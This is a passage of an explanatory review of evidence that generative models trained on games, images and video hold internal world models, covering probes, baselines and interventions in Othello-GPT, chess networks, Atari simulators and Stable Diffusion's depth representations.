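# Emergent world models in generative models trained on images, video, games and sensor data

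## What counts as a world model, and how is one detected inside a network?

An *internal world model* is a representation inside a generative model that tracks the state of the thing the data describe, and that the network uses to predict. A generative model is a neural network that learns to produce data resembling its training data, such as pictures, video clips, game records or sensor readings. For example, a video generator is trained to restore clips corrupted with noise, and a board-game model is trained to predict the next move from the moves so far. This training doesn't supply the distances to objects in the video or the positions of pieces on the board. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, have nevertheless found ways to read such quantities from the numbers inside some of these networks. In some cases they can also change the numbers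 and watch the output change to match.

### Two meanings of one term

In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that minds carry working models of reality and run them to anticipate events. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, later built the same idea into programs that plan ahead. The term "world model" has since spread so widely that *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. The paper distinguishes two overlapping uses, one centred on representing the present situation and the other on simulating how it will change.

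The sense of "world model" that most people meet in the news is a *learned simulator*, a system that can be rolled forward. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) introduced the video generator Sora as a step towards "general purpose simulators of the physical world". The evidence was how the videos looked. Scenes stayed consistent as the camera moved, people often persisted after something hid them, and a man eating a burger could leave bite marks. OpenAI also listed failures, such as glass that did not shatter properly. A current example is *Genie 4*, which Google DeepMind calls a "world model" and which lets users reshape its scenes while they run. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported in October that only selected testers had access.

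A learned simulator does not necessarily contain an internal world model. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) describes video generators as producing "what a viewer would see, not what is". World Labs has a commercial reason to stress this distinction, since it sells software that outputs explicit 3D geometry, but the distinction is real. A convincing street scene does not prove that anything inside the generator corresponds to the street's layout.

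For the internal sense there is a usable definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from a world in some state $w$, which yields an observation $\alpha(w)$, such as a camera image. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the observation into activations, the numbers at its intermediate layers, and the remaining part turns these into an output. The activations contain a world model if some simple function $g$ recovers from them a simplified description $\varphi(w)$ of the world:

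$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is the living room, the observation is what the camera sees, and the simplified description is the robot's place on a floor plan. In practice the equation holds only approximately. $g$ must be simple because a sufficiently complicated $g$ could work out the floor plan from the camera image by itself, so its success would not show that the network represents the floor plan. The definition requires the network only to represent the current state, not to simulate what an action would lead to.

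### The dispute

A model that predicts well may track the state of the world, or it may have learned only surface regularities in its data. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the sceptical view that good performance may come from "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process behind the data. The opposing view is that predicting accurately enough pushes a network to reconstruct that process, because no list of correlations would be long enough.

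Good predictions alone do not show that a network has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a lookup table could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from the sequence of moves, but that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. They also think it possible that many networks combine a partial world model with assorted rules of thumb.

Having a world model matters in practice when inputs differ from the training data. A generator trained on thousands of examples of balls rolling off tables may need only surface regularities to predict the next ordinary case. Those regularities may give the wrong prediction if the ball is unusually heavy or gravity is weaker, whereas a network that represents speed and gravity separately at least has the variables it needs to get the right one.

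### What happens inside the two main kinds of model

A *transformer* works on a sequence of tokens, the units into which its makers cut the data: fragments of words, moves in a game, small blocks of video. A table turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step gathers information from other positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the vector that came in:

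$$h_{\text{next}} = h + (\text{what the layer computes})$$

The vector that accumulates these additions is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, so researchers usually look for representations there. In a next-token transformer, attention covers only tokens that have already appeared. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually followed.

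Othello-GPT is a small board-game model built by Li, Hopkins and colleagues. It has 60 possible tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and eight layers that work on vectors of 512 numbers. A game of 20 moves therefore produces an 8-by-20 grid of activation vectors. If the network represents the state of the board, that representation must be in these vectors.

Image generators mostly work differently. A *latent diffusion model* begins with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture and restore it. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image generator, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. This compressed form is the autoencoder latent, $z_0$. During training, the computer mixes the latent with random noise $\varepsilon$:

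$$z_t = a_t z_0 + s_t \varepsilon$$

The noise level $t$ sets the mix in $z_t$, from almost all picture to almost all noise. A second network receives $z_t$, the noise level and a text description, and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, removes part of it, and repeats. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used 15 such steps. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the clean latent into pixels.

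Sora combines the two designs. It compresses video in both space and time, cuts the result into patches that serve as tokens, and uses a transformer to remove the noise, which makes it a *diffusion transformer*. In any diffusion model, an activation belongs to a particular noise level, layer and position, so a property may be readable at one denoising step but not at another. To look for depth in Stable Diffusion, Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of 16 layers at each of the 15 steps.

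### Reading a property: probes and their baselines

A *probe* is a small model that learns to predict a chosen property from another network's activations. The network itself stays frozen. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio (2017) with an early and influential use of the method. The commonest kind is the linear probe:

$$\text{prediction} = Wh + b$$

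Here $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ holds one weight for each number in $h$ (and one row for each property, if there are several), and $b$ is a constant. The researcher runs the network on many inputs with known answers, records the activations, and chooses $W$ and $b$ to make the probe's errors small. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs not used in the fitting. If it still predicts well, the property is *decodable*.

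For a continuous property such as speed, the usual score is $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors of the probe}}{\text{sum of squared errors when always guessing the mean}}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the mean scores 0. On new data the score can fall below 0. For a property with separate categories, such as whether a square is empty, the score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Accuracy has to be compared with what a probe could score without using any information from the network. About half of the squares in an average Othello position are empty, so a probe that always answers "empty" is right about half the time.

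Even a high score on new data may have little to do with what the network learned, since the property may have been easy to read from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore count a world model as "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers it from the raw input. They illustrate how easily this condition fails with a theorem of Floris Takens, by which a long enough run of readings from a single sensor generally contains a faithful representation of the entire system, including its hidden variables. A network trained on that sensor could appear to have discovered the hidden variables when it had only preserved information already in its input. They add a parallel condition for the output, because a network trained to report sentiment would be expected to represent sentiment internally.

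Researchers therefore use *control baselines*, fitting the same probe to the raw input and to a copy of the network with random, untrained weights. The difference in accuracy between the probe on the trained network and the probes on these baselines shows what training added, and it can be zero. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained transformers on several versions of Othello, including one in which discs never change colour and every game fills the same checkerboard pattern. For that version, probes recovered the board perfectly from the trained network, but also from the list of moves alone and from a network with random weights.

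Baselines matter more when the probe is more powerful. In a second environment, a narrow view of two drifting discs, Brodjian and colleagues used a probe with its own hidden layer. It read the discs' positions and velocities from an untrained network almost as well as from a trained one, with scores within 0.03 of each other on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gap was larger only when discs disappeared for several frames and the network had to keep track of their positions. A linear probe is less likely to score well on an untrained network, but it misses information that the network stores nonlinearly.

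### Changing a property: interventions

A property can be decodable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. To test whether it does, researchers perform an *intervention*, in which they change the activations while the network runs and observe the output. *Steering* is an intervention that shifts the activations along a direction associated with the property, often the direction of a probe's weights.

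Suppose that a network predicts where a ball will be in the next frame, and that one of its activations consists of just two numbers, $h = (h_1, h_2)$. A probe with weights $w = (1, 2)$ and constant $b = 1$ reads the ball's speed, in pixels per frame, as $h_1 + 2h_2 + 1$. For a clip with $h = (2, 1)$ the reading is 5. The shortest shift that raises it to 10 is

$$\Delta h = (10 - 5) \times \frac{w}{w \cdot w} = 5 \times \frac{(1, 2)}{5} = (1, 2)$$

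The activation becomes $(3, 3)$, and the probe now reads $3 + 6 + 1 = 10$.

This second reading is no evidence of anything, because the arithmetic guarantees it. What matters is where the network puts the ball. Say that the later layers move it by $2h_1 + 1$ pixels and ignore $h_2$ altogether, and that in every ordinary clip $h_1$ happens to be exactly twice $h_2$. The probe is then correct on every ordinary clip, yet after the edit the ball moves 7 pixels instead of 10. Other probes with the same constant fit those clips equally well, and their edits turn out differently:

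| Probe weights | Activation after the edit | New reading | Pixels the ball moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | (2, 2.25) | 10 | 5 |
| (1, 2) | (3, 3) | 10 | 7 |
| (1.6, 0.8) | (4.5, 2.25) | 10 | 10 |

The weights (0, 4) pick out a copy of the speed that the network never uses, so the edit has no effect. The weights (1.6, 0.8) point in the direction along which ordinary activations vary, so the edit keeps $h_1$ at twice $h_2$, as it always is.

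Real networks have the same problem. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, traced it to ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear probe. Along each independent direction in which the activations vary, the fitted weight is

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{covariance with the property}}{\text{variance} + \lambda / n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ a penalty on large weights, which ordinary least squares sets to zero. A direction that hardly varies has a tiny denominator, so a trace of covariance, even an accidental one, earns it an enormous weight.

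They tested this on a small transformer that predicts the output of a process with three hidden states, where the correct prediction after any edit is known exactly. On new data the unpenalised probe had less than a tenth of the error of the best penalised one (0.00043 against 0.0049), but steering with it had virtually no effect, whereas the penalised probe steered the network mostly as intended. They also probed the language model Llama-2-7B for people's birth years. Intervening along the unpenalised direction worked no better than not intervening, while the penalised probe roughly halved the remaining error, which is still far from full control. Neither network processes images, and the analysis covers only continuous properties. Emneby and colleagues also chose the penalty by checking which one steered best, so their method still requires intervening on the network.

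A similar failure occurred in the model of drifting discs, a setting closer to video. Brodjian and colleagues shifted the model's activations until the linear probe read the new position exactly, but the predicted frame did not change.

Other interventions don't need a direction from a linear probe. With a nonlinear probe, researchers can adjust the activation in many small steps that each move the probe's reading closer to the target. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had to repeat this at successive layers, because later layers otherwise restore information about the unedited board. Another method copies part of an activation from a run on a different input, which keeps that part within its natural range. This guards against a known problem with edits that create activations the network never normally produces. Such activations may trigger computations the network never normally performs, and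 the output may then change for the wrong reason.

### Three levels of evidence

Decodability is the lowest level of evidence. If a probe beats its baselines, that shows only that training has made the property easier to read. A poor score doesn't rule out that the network uses the property. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at those positions, but changing those activations had no effect on the answer.

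At the next level, a state is *editable* if changing it inside the network changes the output to match what the altered world would have produced, with everything else left intact. The match matters because any large enough disturbance will change an output. Passing this test is good evidence that the network's prediction depends on what the researcher changed, but the dependence may be partial. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a network trained on product reviews in which a single neuron followed the writer's sentiment. Fixing the neuron's value made the generated text positive or negative, but the neuron did not determine which character came next. The network may also use a representation only for some kinds of input. And the researcher may have changed something other than the intended variable. In the disc model, a map fitted from positions to activations moved the predicted disc, apparently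 by writing a half-finished picture of the next frame.

The highest level is correct behaviour *out of distribution*, on inputs unlike the training data. The dispute over surface regularities has practical consequences here, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say this kind of generalisation is often the crucial question. One early test removed a quarter of all possible games from Othello-GPT's training data, and the model still made almost no illegal moves in games that began with the missing opening. It could not have memorised those games, but it may have learned rules of thumb that happen to carry over from one opening to another. Success on unfamiliar inputs is therefore little evidence of mechanism unless an intervention ties it to a particular representation. Failure is ambiguous too, since a network may track the state correctly but make mistakes when turning it into pixels. Researchers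 also have to know what the training data left out, which they can control exactly for a board game but can usually only guess for a generator trained on a large part of the internet's video.

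## What do models trained on games represent?

Board games are well suited to testing for internal world models because a program can replay any game and list what is on every square. Researchers can therefore check a probe's output for each square. They can also work out which moves would be legal on an altered board, so they can test interventions just as strictly. Most of the evidence comes from a network that learned Othello from lists of moves alone.

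### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. A disc can be flipped many times in a game, so knowing who placed it isn't enough to tell whose it is now.

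Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. Each square was an arbitrary token, so the training data did not show that C4 is next to B4, that there is a board, or that discs have colours. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million computer-generated games in which both sides chose legal moves at random. The second version, which most later research uses, could learn which moves are legal but not which are good.

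On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The error rate was 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. The test with the missing opening showed that memorising games can't explain the model's low error rate.

Li and colleagues then fitted a probe for each of the 64 squares at each layer to classify it as black, white or empty. Even the best linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for the best on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh of the eight layers, compared with at least 25.4% on an untrained network. So the network had learned to encode the board in its activations, apparently in a nonlinear form.

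### Flipping one disc

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this board by editing it. They picked a position and a disc, then adjusted the activations at the latest move, from the fourth layer onwards, until the probe classified the disc as the other colour. The list of moves stayed the same, but if the network uses the board, its predictions should now fit the altered position.

A small case shows what this demands. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, White with discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens at F4. That traps E4, which turns black and leaves White with a single disc on D5. White can now play D3, F3 or F5. Next, change E4 back to white inside the network:

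| White's move | Before the edit | After the edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | legal | legal | traps D4 against D5 |
| F5 | legal | legal | traps E5 against D5 |
| F3 | legal | illegal | the disc it trapped, E4, is now White's own |
| C4 | illegal | legal | traps D4 against E4 |
| E6 | illegal | legal | traps E5 against E4 |
| G4 | illegal | legal | traps F4 against E4 |

A network that ignored the edit would keep proposing F3, and nothing would lead it to propose C4, E6 or G4. The network also can't have learned the new answer from examples, because no game reaches the edited board. After the opening move, one side always has four discs and the other has one.

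Li and colleagues ran 1,000 edits that led to reachable boards and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. For each, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted the illegal squares among them and the legal squares left out. Predictions from the unedited network averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. After the edits, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. Every illegal square on the list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the edits produced a perfect list. The success on unreachable boards is more impressive, because the surface regularities of real games give no information about them.

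### Choosing what to ask the probe

The board representation had seemed nonlinear because earlier probes classified discs by colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). In the best layer, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% when classifying by colour.

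The arithmetic explains the gap. For an occupied square, let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. With black as $+1$ and white as $-1$, the colour is

$$c = m \times p$$

A linear probe can't work out a disc's colour from whether the disc is "mine" ($m$) and whose turn it is ($p$), because the colour is the product of the two and no weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ gives their product. It can still identify empty squares. If about half the squares are empty and the probe guesses the colour of the rest, it gets about 75% right, which is what the colour probes scored. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, so Li and colleagues' probes worked.

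The "mine" and "yours" code suits Othello because the rules are the same for both players. The network also seems to build the board this way. Attention heads are the parts of an attention step that gather information separately. Nanda and colleagues found heads that take information only from every other move, some from the current player's moves and others from the opponent's.

Their linear probe on an untrained network scored 34 to 37%, which is lower than always guessing "empty" would score, so the probe was probably badly fitted. A better baseline is to guess the most common state of each square at each turn, which is right 61.8% of the time.

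The linear representation also made editing much simpler. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added its "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at every layer, instead of making many small adjustments. This left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the older method. They could also delete a disc by adding the direction for "empty", which left 0.02 errors.

A linear probe may therefore score poorly because the researcher chose the wrong variable. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. A linear probe for distance would do badly, even though the network represents the quantity that appears in Newton's formula. However, a researcher who tries enough variables will eventually find one that a probe can read, and the edits guard against that risk here.

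### Boards that a probe can read but an edit can't change

Even when a probe with the right labels can decode the board, the network may not use it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks with one to eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it. In the eight-layer network, the probe was already right on 90.8% of squares after the first layer. But changing the board representation inside one-layer networks did not make the predicted moves change to match.

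Edits to the last two layers of the eight-layer network also had no effect on the next move, even though linear probes there were about 99.5% accurate. Edits to the middle layers did change the move, mostly early in the game. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board about halfway through its layers and works out the moves from it there. The last layers would then still contain the board but no longer use it, so an edit would come too late. A network with four layers and one attention head behaved much like the large one, so a model doesn't have to be big to have a usable board, but it does seem to need some layers after the one in which the board is complete.

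These edits changed one layer at a time, which is a harder test than changing many. Nanda and colleagues found that edits worked only when they covered enough layers, perhaps because the network still has the old board from earlier layers or undoes the edit. Failure at a single layer is therefore weaker evidence than failure across all layers. The last two layers are still a clear example of a near-perfect probe score that doesn't show what the network is using at that point.

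### Chess and other networks

Random Othello games are unusual training data, and the linear edits had worked poorly on the version trained on championship games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this version had too little data. He therefore trained networks on 16 million chess games between humans, around 120 times as many games. The networks received each game as plain text ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 ...") and learned to predict the next character, so they also had to learn what counts as a move.

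The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe classified each square as one of 13 states: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. In the best layer, the probe was right for 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network.

Karvonen found the piece that the network was about to move, deleted it from the network's internal board, and sampled five moves. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0% of these moves were legal on a board without the piece. Without the deletion, 40.5% were legal on that board, mostly because the network moved that piece.

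That comparison flatters the method somewhat, since an edit that merely put the network off its favourite move would also raise the score. A second figure is more convincing. Only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only because the piece had gone. An example would be a queen landing on the vacated square. The control was still rougher than in Othello, and deleting one pawn made the positions of other pawns less distinct. (The same networks also represent how skilled the players are, which belongs with the evidence on agents later on.)

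*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested whether the Othello result also depended on using one small architecture. It trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including the much larger Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Earlier training on ordinary text mostly didn't help, and often made performance worse.

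Yuan and Søgaard present their results as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier experiments, but this is hard to accept. Their argument is based on how closely one model's activations match another's after a linear mapping, with similarity scores between 69 and 97%. The models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal predictions about 24 to 38% of the time on the random games. Models that process the same games may have similar activations because the moves are the same, whether or not they track the board. Yuan and Søgaard also did no interventions. Their experiments do show that many architectures can learn the legal moves, but the earlier interventions are still better evidence of what the models use to predict those moves.

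### Is it just a collection of local rules?

A sceptic can accept the evidence from all the edits and still doubt that the network has learned Othello. The network may have learned thousands of separate regularities, each of which works for a few squares, that happen to produce the right board nearly every time when combined. It would then have no general rule that trapped discs change colour.

There is good evidence for the patchwork. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe an early neuron, found in previous work, that activates when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. As stated, the rule doesn't depend on who owned the discs in between, so it can only be a rule of thumb.

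To see how common such neurons are, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity with a short decision tree, a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, this worked well ($R^2$ above 0.7) for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They also switched off the neurons whose trees matched one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a pattern along a certain diagonal. Away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 8% where another pattern did. The neurons evidently do what their trees describe, but in most cases the rest of the network could still predict the move without them.

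Nanda and colleagues found another sign of shortcuts. From about the thirtieth move, the network often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. Late in a game, few squares are empty and many of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to find them with a cruder method than working out the whole board.

The best reply separates two jobs, working out the board from the moves and working out the legal moves from the board. Using local rules for the second job is consistent with having a world model. The trees in Singh and colleagues' experiment take the board as their input, with each square marked as mine, yours or empty. A neuron that detects "this square is empty, the next is yours, the one after is mine" needs the state of those squares as input, and it implements part of the actual rule for legal moves in Othello.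 A programmer would put the rule in a loop and run it for every square and direction, but a transformer can't loop within a layer, so many copies of the rule are unsurprising.

The sceptic's case is stronger when it comes to how Othello-GPT works out who currently owns each disc. Nanda and colleagues point out that the model can't replay the game one move at a time, since that would take about 60 layers and it has only eight. It must do more of the work in parallel, and rules of thumb are an obvious candidate for how. But it may also use other methods. Singh and colleagues cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership forward across the whole game and can't be reduced to short rules.

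Either way, the objection concerns how the network calculates the board, so the intervention results still stand. Editing the network's represented board, even to an impossible position, produces the matching moves. Late in the game, edits still cut errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per position despite the shortcuts. The objection does cast doubt on generality, because separate rules can leave gaps in rare positions, and these would barely affect the 0.01% error rate on ordinary random games. Vafa and colleagues (2024) test for such gaps, and the discussion of laws and familiar patterns returns to their test.

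Some game networks also do things that are hard to describe as pattern matching. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents the best moves for later turns, and that in certain positions its choice of current move depends on them. But Leela receives the board as input and learned to pick strong moves, so it did not have to infer the board state.

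### One board for several games

The patchwork view raises the question of whether a network that learns two games with different rules builds two separate collections of rules, each with its own board, or applies different rules to a single board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of Othello-GPT's size, each on an equal mixture of standard Othello and one variant, with no label in the input to identify the game. In a variant called NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a trapped row change colour. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own.

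The networks mostly used the same representation of the board for the different games they were trained on. A probe fitted on standard Othello could edit the represented board in a NoMidFlip or DelFlank game almost as well as a probe fitted on that variant. In another mixture, the two games had identical rules, but one used scrambled names for the squares. The directions for the two boards had a cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 means that they point the same way, but this rose to 0.98 after the best possible rotation. Rotating randomly shuffled directions raised their similarity only to 0.68. Rotating the activations of a standard game at almost any layer also made the network predict the correct moves under the scrambled names.

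A shared board representation creates a difficulty because many openings are possible in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found that the feed-forward step in the fourth layer marks the squares on which the two games would differ. One attention head in the fifth layer then passes this information on, and later steps apply one set of rules or the other. On openings that fit both games, the network normally splits its probability about evenly between moves legal only in standard Othello (48%) and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Steering these components could raise the standard Othello share to 68% or lower it to 1%. Steering a different head in the fifth layer changed nothing.

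The network behaved differently with DelFlank. A list of more than a few moves that is legal in both games almost never comes from DelFlank. Of 20 million DelFlank games, about 19 would still be legal in both games at move 10. On such lists, probes read the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. A second board was of no use for predicting moves, so the network's representation of it degraded.

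This counts against the strong form of the objection, that the network learns a separate set of correlations between moves for each game. The network could still be using local rules to fill in the shared board. The DelFlank result also suggests that a network keeps track of a world only as far as its training data make that useful, a limit that probably applies more widely.

In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained transformers and three recurrent designs, which update a running memory at each move, on 10 million human chess games. Unlike Karvonen's networks, theirs had the correct board as a training target after every move. Their board tracking is therefore not emergent, and the results show how well these architectures can track a game when trained to do so directly.

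On new human games, the largest transformer got the complete state right, including castling rights and move counters, at 99.96% of positions. On games of random legal moves, it got 72.9% of positions right and followed fewer than 5% of games without a mistake. Much of the drop comes from length. Random games last about 328 moves on average, counting each player's turn, and human games about 69, so the counters may reach values that hardly occur in training. When Walker and Lyons cut the random games to human length, the largest models of the four designs were right at 96.6 to 99.0% of positions, compared with at least 99.95% on human games, even though the rules are the same. Karvonen tested his probes on human games, so their 99.6% accuracy may not hold for all legal positions.

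### From move lists to pixels

Video game frames are a messier input than a list of moves, because a model has to find the objects in the picture before it can track them. Reinforcement learning researchers have trained models to simulate old Atari games. These models generate the next frames from the recent frames and the player's actions, so that a program can practise inside the simulation.

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) introduced a simulator called IRIS. An autoencoder turns each frame into a small set of tokens, and a transformer predicts the tokens of the next frame. After the equivalent of two hours of play, the program trained inside IRIS beat human scores on 10 of 26 games. A later simulator, DIAMOND, uses a diffusion model instead. When *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) compared the two, DIAMOND kept small details consistent from one frame to the next,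 while IRIS sometimes changed them.

Both work well as simulators. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, looked at what they represent, using 10,000 frames each from *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and *Pong*, a simple form of table tennis. The true positions came from the game's own memory. For *Breakout*, linear probes had these $R^2$ scores in the best layer of each model:

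| Property | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.9989 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| Score | 0.9998 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The paddle and score results don't show that the model has learned to represent either one, since a probe reads them just as well from the pixels. The ball looks more promising, but the pixel baseline is suspect. A weighted sum of pixels ought to be able to locate a ball against an empty background, yet the baseline's $R^2$ scores are negative (−1.31 and −0.48). Overfitting may explain this, because a colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, more than the 8,000 frames available for fitting each probe.

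For IRIS, the autoencoder that makes the tokens is a better baseline. Probes could already read the ball's horizontal position from it with a score of 0.83, and the transformer, which learns to predict, raised this by only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the autoencoder finds the objects and the transformer handles how they move. That is plausible, but the probes tested only positions in a single frame, not the ball's speed or direction, which a predictor has to add.

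DIAMOND's noise-removing network shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it. Linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position best at the network's narrowest point and did worse than guessing the average in the earliest stages. At one of the enlarging stages, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a nonlinear one 0.91, so the position was encoded there, but not in a form that a linear probe could read. In *Pong*, which has fewer objects, linear probes did much better on both models, scoring 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

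In *Breakout*, Zhang also shifted the activations in one of IRIS's middle layers along the probes' directions by increasing amounts. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97. This doesn't establish Zhang's conclusion that the network uses the representations, because a larger shift in almost any direction would change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions.

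The effects were also small. At the largest shift reported, the predicted tokens changed by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ) of 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. A divergence of 0.002 is roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 53% of the time. The divergence measures only how much the predictions changed, so even a large value would not show whether the ball had moved.

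The test that Othello-GPT passed has not yet been done here. It would involve shifting the ball inside the simulator, then checking that the next frame shows it in the new place and that it bounces from there. With a linear probe, the model of two drifting discs failed at the first of these steps, so a score of 0.85 in *Breakout* is no reason to expect the simulator to pass.

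## Do image and video generators represent three-dimensional space?

Depth is the closest thing in a picture to a board position in a game such as Othello. The positions of objects in space determine what a camera records, and a network trained on pictures gets only the recording. It's hard to tell whether such a network works out the distances anyway. A program can list what is on every square of a game board, but nobody can measure the distances in a street that an image generator has invented, so researchers mostly have to rely on other networks' estimates for the correct answers. They also have no rules as exact as Othello's for determining what an edited picture should look like.

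### Depth in Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues chose a version of Stable Diffusion that was trained without depth information. They generated 1,000 images from varied captions and discarded any that were offensive, visibly corrupted or without real depth, such as black-and-white comics. They used 246 of the remaining 617 images to fit the probes and 371 to test them. The labels came from two other networks, MiDaS, which estimates how far away each part of an image is, and TRACER, which outlines the salient object, the one that stands out most from its background.

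The probes were very small. In the layers where they worked best, the network holds a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,280 numbers in each, and a depth probe applies the same 1,280 weights to every cell. This gives a coarse depth map, which the researchers enlarged to compare with the one from MiDaS. For salient objects they used the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when two outlines match perfectly and 0 when they don't overlap:

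$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times \text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area of the first} + \text{area of the second}}$$

For depth they used the root-mean-square error. MiDaS estimates only relative depth, so the units are arbitrary and the error means little except next to a baseline:

| Probed network | Salient object, step 5 | Salient object, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
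|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-removing network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Untrained noise-removing network | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The gap between the trained and untrained networks is large, so training made both properties decodable. Chen and colleagues don't report how well a probe would score by guessing the average depth for each part of the picture, which would be a useful baseline. The ground at the bottom of a picture is usually near and the background at the top is usually far, so a probe could do fairly well this way if the activations indicate where each cell is.

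Depth was easier to read from the attention layers than from the convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring cells. Depth became easier to read from the convolutional layers where the network had shrunk the picture to 8 by 8 cells, so that a neighbourhood covered much of the scene. These results make sense if depth has to be worked out from the whole picture, since a grey patch could be a nearby wall or a distant sky, and only its surroundings can show which.

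### A layout before there is a picture

By step 5 of 15, the depth probe had nearly reached its final accuracy, although the decoded picture still looked like noise. The salient-object probe found a rough outline at step 2. When Chen and colleagues ran existing image models on the half-finished pictures, TRACER, which detects salient objects, could not find the objects, and MiDaS, which estimates depth, failed until step 11.

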